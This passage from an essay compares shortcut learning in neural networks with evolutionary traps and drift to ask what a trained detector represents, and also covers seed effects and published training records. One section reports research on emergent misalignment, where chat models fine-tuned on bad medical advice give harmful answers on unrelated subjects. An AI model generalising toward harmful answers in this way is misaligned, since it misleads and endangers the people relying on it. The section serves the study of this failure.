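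This matters because disease rates differ from place to place. At one of the hospitals, a network distinguished inpatient ward images from emergency department images without error in 6,254 tests. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of ward patients and 32.8% of emergency department patients, so a network meant to detect pneumonia can improve its predictions by identifying where the image was taken. According to *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a classifier trained on two hospital systems identified the hospital instead of relevant features of the lungs.

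This is not strictly Fodor's problem, because pneumonia and the ward were not coextensive. Both departments had patients with and without the disease, so the data contained cases that separated the two properties, the equivalent of pellets. The ward still helped because lungs on an X-ray are often ambiguous, and any extra clue to the odds lowers the average error. A network will drop a property only if it adds nothing once the network has used the others, so having some cases where the property and the right answer differ is not enough. Selection has the same limitation, since a cue that slightly improves an animal's odds is worth using.

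Later work found more examples of the problem and ways to reduce it. The 2020 study used adversarial training, which trains a second network to infer the unwanted property from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to prevent this while still detecting pneumonia. These classifiers did better on X-rays from new hospital systems. The method provides some of the benefit of varied data, but someone must first specify the property to remove.

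*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses classifiers that detect a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses an image-generating program to redraw healthy X-rays so that they show a given disease, and looks for other things that the program adds along with the disease. It finds the same additions in a large proportion of real X-rays. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) shows that shortcuts also affect networks that outline parts of an image instead of classifying the whole.

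The drain and hospital problems need different remedies. Adding X-rays from fifty more hospitals would make the look of any one hospital's images a poor guide to disease. It would do much less to separate drains from collapsed lungs, because doctors everywhere put drains in patients with collapsed lungs. Images of collapsed lungs before treatment, and of recovered lungs with the drain still in place, would help separate the two.

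### Beetles and bottles

Evolved organisms also rely on shortcuts. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz came across a male jewel beetle in Western Australia that was trying to mate with a beer bottle. They set out four similar bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males eventually mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it. Like female jewel beetles, the bottles were large and golden brown, and they had small bumps near the base, similar to the dimples that cover the females.

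Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, define such traps as cases where rapid change leads animals to prefer poor resources to ones that would better help them survive and reproduce. Before there were bottles, the beetles' surroundings had presumably contained very few large, brown, bumpy, shiny things other than female beetles. Seasons, droughts and predators had not separated these features from the property of being a female beetle.

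It is less clear which of the bottle's properties attracted the males. KUNC points to the bumps, and reports that the beetles lost interest when the brewers switched to smooth glass. Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, think the shine was probably responsible. They tested another Australian jewel beetle, using blue traps and model beetles with either a glossy or a matte finish. In sunshine, glossy traps attracted males 51% of the time and matte traps 14%, while under cloud the finish made no reliable difference. Glossy models attracted an average of 1.3 beetles in ten minutes, compared with 0.6 for matte ones. But smooth glass is also shiny, so if KUNC is right about the new bottles, shine alone was not enough for the species that courted the old ones. The old bottles presented both cues together without a female,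 so separating the cues from each other took an experiment with painted models.

Many insects that breed in water find it by horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Light becomes polarised in this way when it reflects off a smooth, dark surface. Robertson and Horváth report that natural water polarises 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, whereas asphalt, glass buildings and solar panels can polarise 80% to 100% at the best angles. The insects prefer these surfaces to water and lay eggs on them, where the eggs die. The laws of optics guarantee that calm water polarises light. But polarised light was a reliable sign of water only because the landscape had hardly any other large, smooth, dark surfaces until people built roads.

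Environmental change can also break the link between two properties without introducing a new object. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* describes how a warming climate makes temperature a less reliable sign of when to breed, and connects changes in lake sturgeon spawning with lower larval survival.

These traps weaken the case that ecological history separates properties better than training data does. But we can't use them to estimate how often ecological history fails to separate properties, because biologists notice a trap when an animal does something conspicuously harmful, and nobody keeps a list of the decoys that animals ignore.

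In *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles*, networks learned to classify parts of trees from the signals a beetle's light receptors would produce. The trained networks always classified a green insect trap as a leaf, and they usually classified one of two purple traps as bark, where the females of one species lay their eggs. These traps also attract real beetles, so networks with a beetle's colour vision and a similar range of things to sort confused some of the same things as the beetle. This is some evidence that the confusion comes from the eyes and the surroundings, and would arise under either gradient training or natural selection.

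The two histories differ in what happens after the trap appears. Males that court bottles leave fewer offspring, so if some males inherit a tendency to ignore bottles, selection will begin to separate bottles from females. Selection may act too late, though, because traps can cause severe and rapid population declines, as Robertson and Horváth note. A network whose training has ended does not change in response to a counterexample unless someone trains it again.

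### Can a varied past prepare a lineage for something new?

Natural environments do not change at random, since an animal in a new habitat still has to eat, avoid predators and find mates, although the details differ. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated evolution under this kind of change to test whether such evolution prepares organisms for conditions they have never met.

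Their simplest organisms were electronic circuits with four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. A typical goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), which is true if x differs from y or w differs from z. Some populations evolved towards this goal throughout, while for others the goal changed every 20 generations in a run of 100,000. For example, one XOR might become EQ, which is true when its two inputs are the same.

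With a fixed goal, a circuit can produce the right outputs without any part that compares x with y. When the goals changed, the comparison of x with y varied while the rest of the task stayed the same, and the circuits evolved a distinct part for each subtask. When the goal switched back to an earlier one, these circuits often adapted in a single generation, with one or two mutations. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about twelve times as many generations to adapt to such a switch.

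The researchers then mixed equal numbers of both kinds of circuit and gave them goals that were new to both. Descendants of the circuits with a varied past took over in about 75% of runs when the goal combined familiar subtasks in a new way, and in about 70% when one of the subtasks was new. They had no advantage when the goal was random. The same team also evolved RNA molecules towards particular folded shapes. Descendants of the molecules with a varied past took over in about 68% of runs when the new shape combined familiar components in a new way, but a varied past made no significant difference when a component was new.

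These lineages became readier to evolve. A circuit still gives wrong outputs when the goal first changes, and becomes correct only after some mutations. Similarly, a varied past might help a beetle's descendants evolve to avoid bottles over several generations, but it would not help a male already on a bottle. The effect on the individual male matters more for the content of a state in a living animal.

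Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, found that variety alone may not be enough. They simulated networks of genes that control how a body develops. Selection favoured three insect-like bodies in turn, all from a family of eight that combined the same few parts in different ways. The three bodies fit two descriptions equally well, "one of these three" and "any body in the family", so the experiment closely resembles a disjunction problem. After evolution, the researchers fed the gene networks random starting values to see which bodies they tended to produce.

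The results depended heavily on how fast the environment changed. When the target changed every two generations, the networks settled on an average body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. At an intermediate rate, they produced all three targets and occasionally three other members of the family, but no rate produced all eight members. Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, as did penalising strong connections between genes. Penalising every connection equally, which favoured networks with few connections, produced the whole family.

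The three environments were the same in each of these runs, so the penalty determined which of the two descriptions applied. When the penalty was too high, the networks learned nothing. Real organisms may face such a penalty for maintaining the interactions between their genes, and engineers often add one to the error of an artificial network. Both evolution and gradient training can therefore learn more from limited variety in this way.

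### What it takes to cope with every change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it continues to do well when its environment changes.

They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility U. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting a colour to red or moving an object a fixed distance. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable.

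Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, one can reconstruct the causal network upstream of the utility, including all its arrows and probabilities, from the agent's choices alone. If the agent has a small regret δ, one can reconstruct an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and whose probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to δ.

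The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified example with the frog, suppose snapping is better than waiting by A under one intervention, and waiting is better by B under another. If the first occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, an ideal frog snaps when pA > (1 − p)B. It therefore switches at p = B/(A + B), so finding that point gives the ratio of A to B. With enough such points, one can work out the probabilities that produced them.

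The theorem has strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable, including those it cannot observe. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, which is true of a classifier but not of most animals. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments where some variable makes no difference to the expected utility. The agent is also told which intervention has taken place. This last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem covers that agent too.

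Others have since extended the result. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what agents must hold in memory when they have to infer from their own experience what has changed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a parallel result for new goals instead of new environments. An agent that maximises only its immediate result is an exception, because it does not need to learn how its actions change the world. A frog deciding whether to snap, or a network labelling one picture, is close to that case.

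The theorem specifies how much separation would leave no doubt about whether an agent distinguishes the properties in a disjunction problem. An agent that did well however flies, food, specks and wings were varied independently would have to contain the information that distinguishes them. Jewel beetles and X-ray classifiers are far from being such agents, and the theorem does not guarantee that any training produces one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. In their example, a learner with unlimited pairs of features and labels can work out how often each pair occurs, but generally cannot tell whether the labels cause the features or the reverse.

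Richens and Everitt prove that the information is present in the agent's policy as a whole. They do not claim that any particular inner state carries any particular part of it, so philosophers could still disagree about what a given state represents, even in a perfectly robust agent.

### Fitting the world without looking for its causes

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks both adjust an enormous number of connections until they fit an enormous number of examples, and then treat new cases like similar old ones. Neither usually finds the rules behind its data, on this account. They call this direct fit and compare it with evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of why the adaptations work.

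Hasson and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range almost perfectly, but predicted poorly from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. It had fitted the wave where it had data but had not learned the rule. They then trained the network across the whole range on a curve that followed the sine wave only in the middle and varied irregularly on either side. The network fitted this curve just as well. They call the region that the training examples cover the interpolation zone, and compare a network outside its zone to an organism outside its niche, which may die.

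This picture helps explain why having many examples is not enough. In the network with two weights, a and b were equal in every clip, so all the clips lie on the line a = b. A billion more clips would fill that line more densely, but the wingless pellet, with a = 1 and b = 0, would still be outside the zone.

I think direct fit is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem once the interpolation zone is large enough. The two may seem to conflict because networks ignore causes under direct fit, whereas the theorem implies that robust agents must learn them.

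A network that had fitted examples of every kind of intervention would meet the theorem's conditions. One could then reconstruct a causal model from its behaviour, even if the network only compared new cases with old ones.

### Do broad training data reverse the comparison?

The X-ray classifiers learned from a handful of hospitals, but many networks now learn from far more varied data. Hasson and colleagues describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, whereas a person can recognise about 5,000 faces. The network identified people who were not in its training data, and scored 95% to 99% on standard tests. They expect that the network would perform more like a human if trained on only 5,000 people, and that it would do worse on East Asian faces if trained only on Western faces. On this account, the network outperforms people because its data separate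 identity from angle, lighting and expression more thoroughly than a person's experience does.

The same should hold for other properties that vary from picture to picture. A large collection of photographs covers more places, climates and species than the ancestors of any one frog encountered, and no single camera or background accompanies the right answer in every picture. Broad training data therefore probably separate these properties better than an animal's history does. This is an inference from the range of the data, since nobody seems to have measured how far an animal's history and a network's training data each separate the same set of properties.

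Broader training data does less to separate properties that occur together everywhere. Images from every hospital in the world would still show chest drains beside collapsed lungs. Photographs also leave out much of what matters to an animal. Two mushrooms may look alike in every picture although one is poisonous, and a network can learn that they differ only if someone has labelled them or the data include text about them. An animal that eats the poisonous one suffers the effects without any label.

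Ecology also has a source of counterexamples that a collection of photographs lacks. The more birds rely on stripes to recognize wasps, the more stripes help a harmless fly survive. Selection on such mimics therefore tends to separate a sign from what it stands for where other animals depend on the sign. Photographers have no comparable reason to take pictures that expose a network's mistakes. Engineers can collect such pictures deliberately, but they first have to find out which property the network relies on.

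## What decides when two properties never separate

Some pairs of properties occur together in every training example. If the trained network later receives an input with only one of the two, it still gives some answer, and something other than the examples must have determined that answer. The network with two weights shows how this can happen when one of its inputs is stronger than the other.

### A tie that the examples cannot break

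Suppose the right answer t is +1 for a clip with a fly and −1 for any other clip. The input a is +1 if something small, dark and moving appears and −1 otherwise. The input b is +3 if wings appear and −3 otherwise, so its signal is three times as strong as a's. In every training clip, both inputs have the same sign as t, so a = t and b = 3t. As before, the output is y = ua + vb and the error is ½(y − t)².

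Each update changes u by −η(y − t)a and v by −η(y − t)b. Because b is always 3a, v changes by three times as much as u, so 3u − v keeps its starting value however many clips the program uses and whatever their order. The clips determine only that u + 3v ends at 1, which makes the output right for every clip.

If both weights start at zero, 3u − v stays at 0 and training ends at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. For a wingless pellet, a is 1 and b is −3, so the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This network relies on the wings and classifies the pellet as not a fly. If the weights start at u = 1.5 and v = −0.5 instead, 3u − v stays at 5 and training ends at u = 1.6 and v = −0.2. These weights fit every clip just as well, but the output for the pellet is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so this network relies on the small, dark, moving speck and classifies the pellet as a fly.

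The two networks give identical outputs throughout training. The speck network also starts with an output of 0 for every clip, since 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, so it makes the same errors as the wing network at every step and receives the same updates. In both runs, training adds a total of 0.1 to u and 0.3 to v. The networks' answers about the pellet differ only because u and v had different starting values.

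Gradient descent favours the stronger signal when the weights start at zero. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, consider a model that, like this one, learns only weights that act linearly on the output. They note that when many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squares. A strong signal needs only a small weight, so it gets a large share of the influence.

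Whether the starting weights override this bias depends on their size. The network classifies the pellet as a fly only if 3u − v starts above 4/3. If the program draws both starting weights at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens in about one run in 80,000, but with a standard deviation of 1 it happens in about a third of runs. So either a bias shared by all runs or random differences in their starting weights can break the tie.

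Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, much like the penalty on gene connections in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations. This would gradually remove the leftover value of 3u − v, turning the speck network into the wing network.

### Colour before shape, shape before texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a shared bias of this sort in image classifiers. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. A network could then classify every training picture correctly from either feature alone.

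When colour and shape went together, a simple linear classifier could decode colour from the trained network's inner activity almost perfectly, but shape much less well. When shape and texture went together, it could decode shape better than texture. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it perfectly predicted the right answer.

The same ranking of colour, shape and texture appeared in untrained networks of two designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Training mostly amplified a difference that the design and the random starting weights had already produced.

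Decoding shows what information a layer contains, but the network may not use that information to produce its answer. Hermann and Lampinen therefore also measured reliance directly, in a simpler network with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature that a single layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that takes several layers to extract, because it depends on whether certain inputs differ. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the right answer only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

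### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that influence which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how often the feature goes with the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract and use it. To vary them independently, the researchers generated data with two features and amplified one of the signals.

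When both features were accurate 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less accurate than the other. Adding layers strengthened the bias. A standard image network showed a similar bias on pictures where one feature was the colour of a circle and the other was the colour of a square. It relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. In bird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at classifying birds shown against a misleading background.

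Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification (the strength of its signal) and μ, a number that rises with predictivity. μ is about 1.28 for a feature that predicts correctly 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that does so 85% of the time. By this rule, the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's.

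They also prove that linear networks are unbiased, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The conflict arises because they measure bias by whether a small change in a feature's amplification alters the pattern of the network's outputs, apart from their overall scale. In a linear network, it does not. But for signals of strength 1 and 3, the function they derive is, up to scale, 0.1a + 0.3b. This is the wing network, which is unbiased by their measure, but its output still follows the wings in every conflict.

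*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) helps explain why available features have this advantage. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a very wide network's outputs change during training. The kernel divides what the network has to learn into separate directions, each with a number λ. Training for a time T multiplies the error in a direction by e^(−ηλT), so the network learns directions with a large λ first. In the two-weight example, λ is 1² + 3² = 10 for the direction in which the inputs agree and 0 for the direction in which they conflict, so training never reduces the error in the second direction.

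The data that Lim and colleagues studied contained some conflicts. In one collection, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water and 5% did not. For linear networks, they showed that the features of the largest groups of examples still have more influence at the end of training. In a simplified case, a group's feature ends with a weight of π/(σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within groups. If σ² is 1, a group with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and a group with 10% gets 0.09. If σ² is close to zero, both weights are close to 1, and the size of the group hardly matters.

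Earlier studies attributed shortcuts to training's tendency to maximise the margin, roughly the distance between the examples and the boundary separating the answers. Lim and colleagues found that a preference for shortcuts can persist even when the training method controls the margin.

The balance between availability and predictivity also depends on the kind of network and the amount of data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity features, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain binary digits are 1. Adding digits makes such a feature less available, and adding noise makes it less predictive. Transformers, the design behind most language models, coped better with noise than plain layered networks did, but had more trouble with long parities. (The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the design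 may not explain the whole difference.)

When Paren's data contained two features and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature. They did worse with 8,000 examples, five short features that were each right 60% of the time, and one longer feature that was always right. With this data, both struggled to learn the longer feature once it had ten or more digits, or fourteen if the short ones had only two.

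Paren's features sometimes conflicted during training, so a larger data set contained more conflicting cases to learn from. Coextensive properties never conflict, so more examples would not weaken the bias.

Earlier training can change the bias. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted two rules. In one task, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing", a grammatical feature, and also had "the" before "a", a surface feature. Models that had trained on little text tended to sort by the surface feature, although they could sort by the grammatical one when it was the only rule that fitted. A model that had trained on about 30 billion words favoured the grammatical rule with some regularity. So models need far less text to extract a grammatical feature than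 to favour it over a surface one.

### Identical data, different seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed shows how much those choices affect the result.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

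The researchers then tested sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that used grammar and the runs that matched words in separate basins of the error landscape. A ridge of higher error lies between these basins, so ordinary training steps are unlikely to carry a network from one to the other.

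D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.5 with a period of 5 days gives the same early growth as a transmission rate of 0.4 with a period of 10 days, since both come to 0.3. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on the value of D it starts from, and pairs that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

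D'Amour and colleagues' example from genetics is closer to the disjunction problem. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers who predict a trait from someone's genes usually keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The predictors did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and accuracy on the British group only weakly predicted accuracy on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135).

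Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they trained a speech model six times from identical starting weights, changing only the random seed. On recordings like the training data, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the first recordings did worst.

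Because the starting weights were the same, the differences must have arisen during training. Turning off dropout, which disables random units at each step, left 78% of the spread in the study's main measure, the gap in errors between ethnic groups. The order of the training examples is probably the main source, although the researchers did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Order makes no difference in the two-weight network, but it can in a deep network, where each update affects what the next one does. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed without removing it.

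Luck may matter less in large language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds disagreed in their predictions of text. Larger models diverged partway through training and then grew more alike again, while smaller ones never reconverged. But these results are averages, which can hide differences between runs, and the 100 BERT runs also agreed well on average.

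### Narrow harm and general harm

Language models can also be biased toward a general rule over a narrow one when both fit the training data. A chat model fine-tuned (trained further) on bad medical advice often gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the general rule "give harmful answers", because none of them shows how to answer questions about other subjects.

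In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why training tends to arrive at the general rule, which experts in a survey had failed to predict. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 60% of its answers to medical questions contained bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The model could also learn the narrow rule. When the researchers added a penalty for any change in how it answered questions outside medicine, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

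The researchers compared the two solutions in three versions of the experiment, which differed in how much of the model the fine-tuning could adjust. The general solution was more efficient. It reached a lower error on the medical examples with a smaller overall change to the model. It was also more stable. When they added random noise to what the model had learned, the narrow solution's error rose faster at every level of noise. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it went back to the general solution.

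A preference for small changes also produced the wing network. But the wing and speck networks fitted their data equally well, whereas here the general solution fits better, so the updates themselves push the model towards it. Oddly, a tendency to give harmful answers about everything fits medical examples better than a tendency to give bad medical advice. Perhaps the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and then gives good advice, which the error measure penalises heavily. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, though, so this may not be the full explanation.

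Other researchers dispute how broadly the general solution applies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that, across twelve combinations of model and training data, answers were less harmful the further a question lay from the training questions, as measured in the original model's activity (average rank correlation −0.73). Switching the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content the same, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as response length.

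Soligo and colleagues report that fine-tuning models on different data sets produces the same internal direction for misalignment. In one of Li and colleagues' models, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure computer code were unrelated, at −0.04.

The comparison between the narrow and general solutions still holds after these findings, but they raise another possibility, that the model may have learned to give harmful answers to questions like those in its training data. A model with that rule would look generally misaligned on any test whose questions resembled its training data closely enough.

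### Drift and simple forms

Evolution can also settle on one of two equally useful traits. Suppose half the frogs in a pond detect flies by their wings and half detect them as small, dark, moving specks, and both kinds catch the same flies. Some frogs will leave more offspring than others by luck, and eventually one kind will die out. This is called genetic drift, and each kind is equally likely to survive. If a single new mutant is no better or worse than the other 99 frogs in its pond, its descendants have a one in a hundred chance of taking over.

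Drift resembles the effect of the random seed in network training, but mutation produces some variants more often than others. If mutations that produce wing detectors are ten times as common as those that produce speck detectors, wing detectors will take over about ten times as often, even if neither has an advantage.

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) showed that evolution can strongly favor symmetric shapes even when other shapes are equally fit. In their simulation, genes coded for square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, and every shape made of 16 tiles had the same, highest fitness. The 17 most symmetric of these are only about a millionth of the 13,079,255 possible shapes, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over populations.

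Symmetric shapes are common because they need fewer instructions. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a monkey typing at random, which is extremely unlikely to type a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if the string just repeats 01, a 21-character program can print it, and the monkey is far more likely to type that program. A shape that repeats one part likewise leaves much of the genome free to vary, so many genomes produce it. The probability that random genes produce a given form is at most 2^(−cK − d), where K is the form's complexity and c and d are constants, so this limit falls exponentially as complexity increases.

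The researchers found similar patterns in nature. RNA molecules of 30 units can fold into about three million structures, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Random sampling of genetic sequences predicted fairly well how common each of these was. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the argument to biomorphs, creatures that grow by simple rules in a computer program Richard Dawkins wrote.

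Networks may have a related bias. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and that stochastic gradient descent finds these functions about as often as random sampling does. If so, gradient descent and evolution both tend towards simple solutions for partly the same reason. But what counts as simple depends on the system. An image network can extract colour easily, while a biological form is simple if it needs few genetic instructions. And tiles and RNA are shapes rather than detectors, so the idea that mutation also tends to produce simple detectors first is an extrapolation.

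### Was the favoured property selected for?

The tile simulation selected for having 16 tiles but not for symmetry. Lopsided shapes of 16 tiles did just as well, and symmetric ones became common because mutation produced them often. The same reasoning seems to apply to a classifier that comes to rely on colour when colour and shape always go together in training. Relying on shape would have given the same error on every training picture, so training did not favour colour for being more accurate. If content depends on selection alone, the classifier's inner state does not definitely mean *red* or definitely mean *triangular*. The classifier may still respond in a definite way, giving the answer for red triangles to every red square and to no blue triangle.

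Sober's toy is consistent with this. The holes sort the toy's contents, and in training the comparison of the network's answer with the label does the sorting. That comparison would accept an answer based on shape just as readily as one based on colour. The network's bias towards colour is a property of what is being sorted, so it does not correspond to the holes.

A better objection is that selection depends on what actually caused success. A heart has the function of pumping even if some other organ could have pumped just as well. Similarly, this classifier got the right answers by responding to colour, and it never developed a shape detector. On this view, training selected for responding to colour.

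This is reasonable for a network that used colour alone from the start, but it gives a strange result for the speck network. When that network learned to recognise flies, its output for a clip with a fly rose from 0 to 1. The change in u accounts for 0.1 of that rise and the change in v for 0.9, as in the wing network. If content depends on what caused the improvement, both networks mainly represent wings, even though the speck network classifies a wingless pellet as a fly. Its reliance on specks came from its starting weights, not from any update.

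One could reply that a state's content should depend on which property the system responds to. Neander's treatment of the frog suggests a view like this, since it limits the content of the frog's state to properties its eye can respond to. Selection would then explain why a state is a detector at all, while bias and luck would help determine what it detects. The speck and wing networks would have different contents, which fits how they treat new cases. Researchers could also investigate content by presenting the two properties in conflict.

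This reply brings back the problem of Joan and the small fox, because a state that means whatever triggers it can never be mistaken. A defender can limit the content to the response that produced right answers during training, and count responses due to damage or noise as errors. That accounts for some mistakes but not all of them. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, its state would mean *drain*, and it would be correct about a patient whose drain was still in but whose lung had already recovered.

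The response may not pick out a single property either. The wing network's output is a weighted mixture, so *wings* is at best an approximate description of what the network responds to. If the wings are out of view (b = 0), a small dark moving thing still produces an output of 0.1, which is weak evidence for a fly.

A teleosemanticist can say more about a bias that has its own history of selection. The language model that favoured grammar over word order acquired this tendency from billions of words of earlier text, in which rules based on grammar and on word order presumably often gave different results. That earlier training may therefore have separated the two rules, although the sorting task did not. The frog's eye is likewise a product of earlier selection. The advantage colour has over shape in an untrained network has no such history, and neither do the starting weights of the speck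 network. Someone who holds that only selection can determine content would have to say that the speck and wing networks represent the same thing, even though they classify every wingless pellet differently.

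## What a complete training record can show

The speck and wing networks make the same errors at every step, so a graph of the error during training would not distinguish them, but a copy of their starting weights would. Engineers can save such copies and nearly everything else that happens in a training run, whereas there is no record of what the frog's ancestors snapped at.

### Who publishes a full record

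A full training record contains the data, the order in which the program used them, the code, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from the start and from many later points in the run. Each checkpoint should also include the optimizer's state, such as momentum from earlier steps, because the next update depends on it. With this record, a researcher can restart the run at any checkpoint and look up which examples the program used at any step.

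Several groups now publish most or all of a model's training record. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) released 386 full training states from a family of language models with 150 million to 3 billion weights, and anyone can trace a checkpoint back to the documents it was trained on. The research institute Ai2 releases its Olmo models with training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) released similar materials for Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, but with only the major intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from each main stage of training.

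Even careful records have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of part of the training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, with extra documents inserted. The log of what the processors had read matched the planned order of the data in all 93,632 rows, but the researchers had kept that log only for updates 18,001 to 23,852.

Outsiders know much less about most commercial models. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that people use closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through an interface, without access to the design or to the path training took. Other companies publish the final weights but not the data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases for 24 kinds of information about pretraining. The 27 releases with open weights provided between 1 and 10 of them, and none provided the training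 code or enough detail to reconstruct the data. The 14 fully open releases provided between 14 and 18. When newer models were compared with their predecessors, scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in 6. The companies themselves may still have full records.

### Replaying a run exactly

The same data, code and seeds can produce slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different processors combine the parts in different orders.

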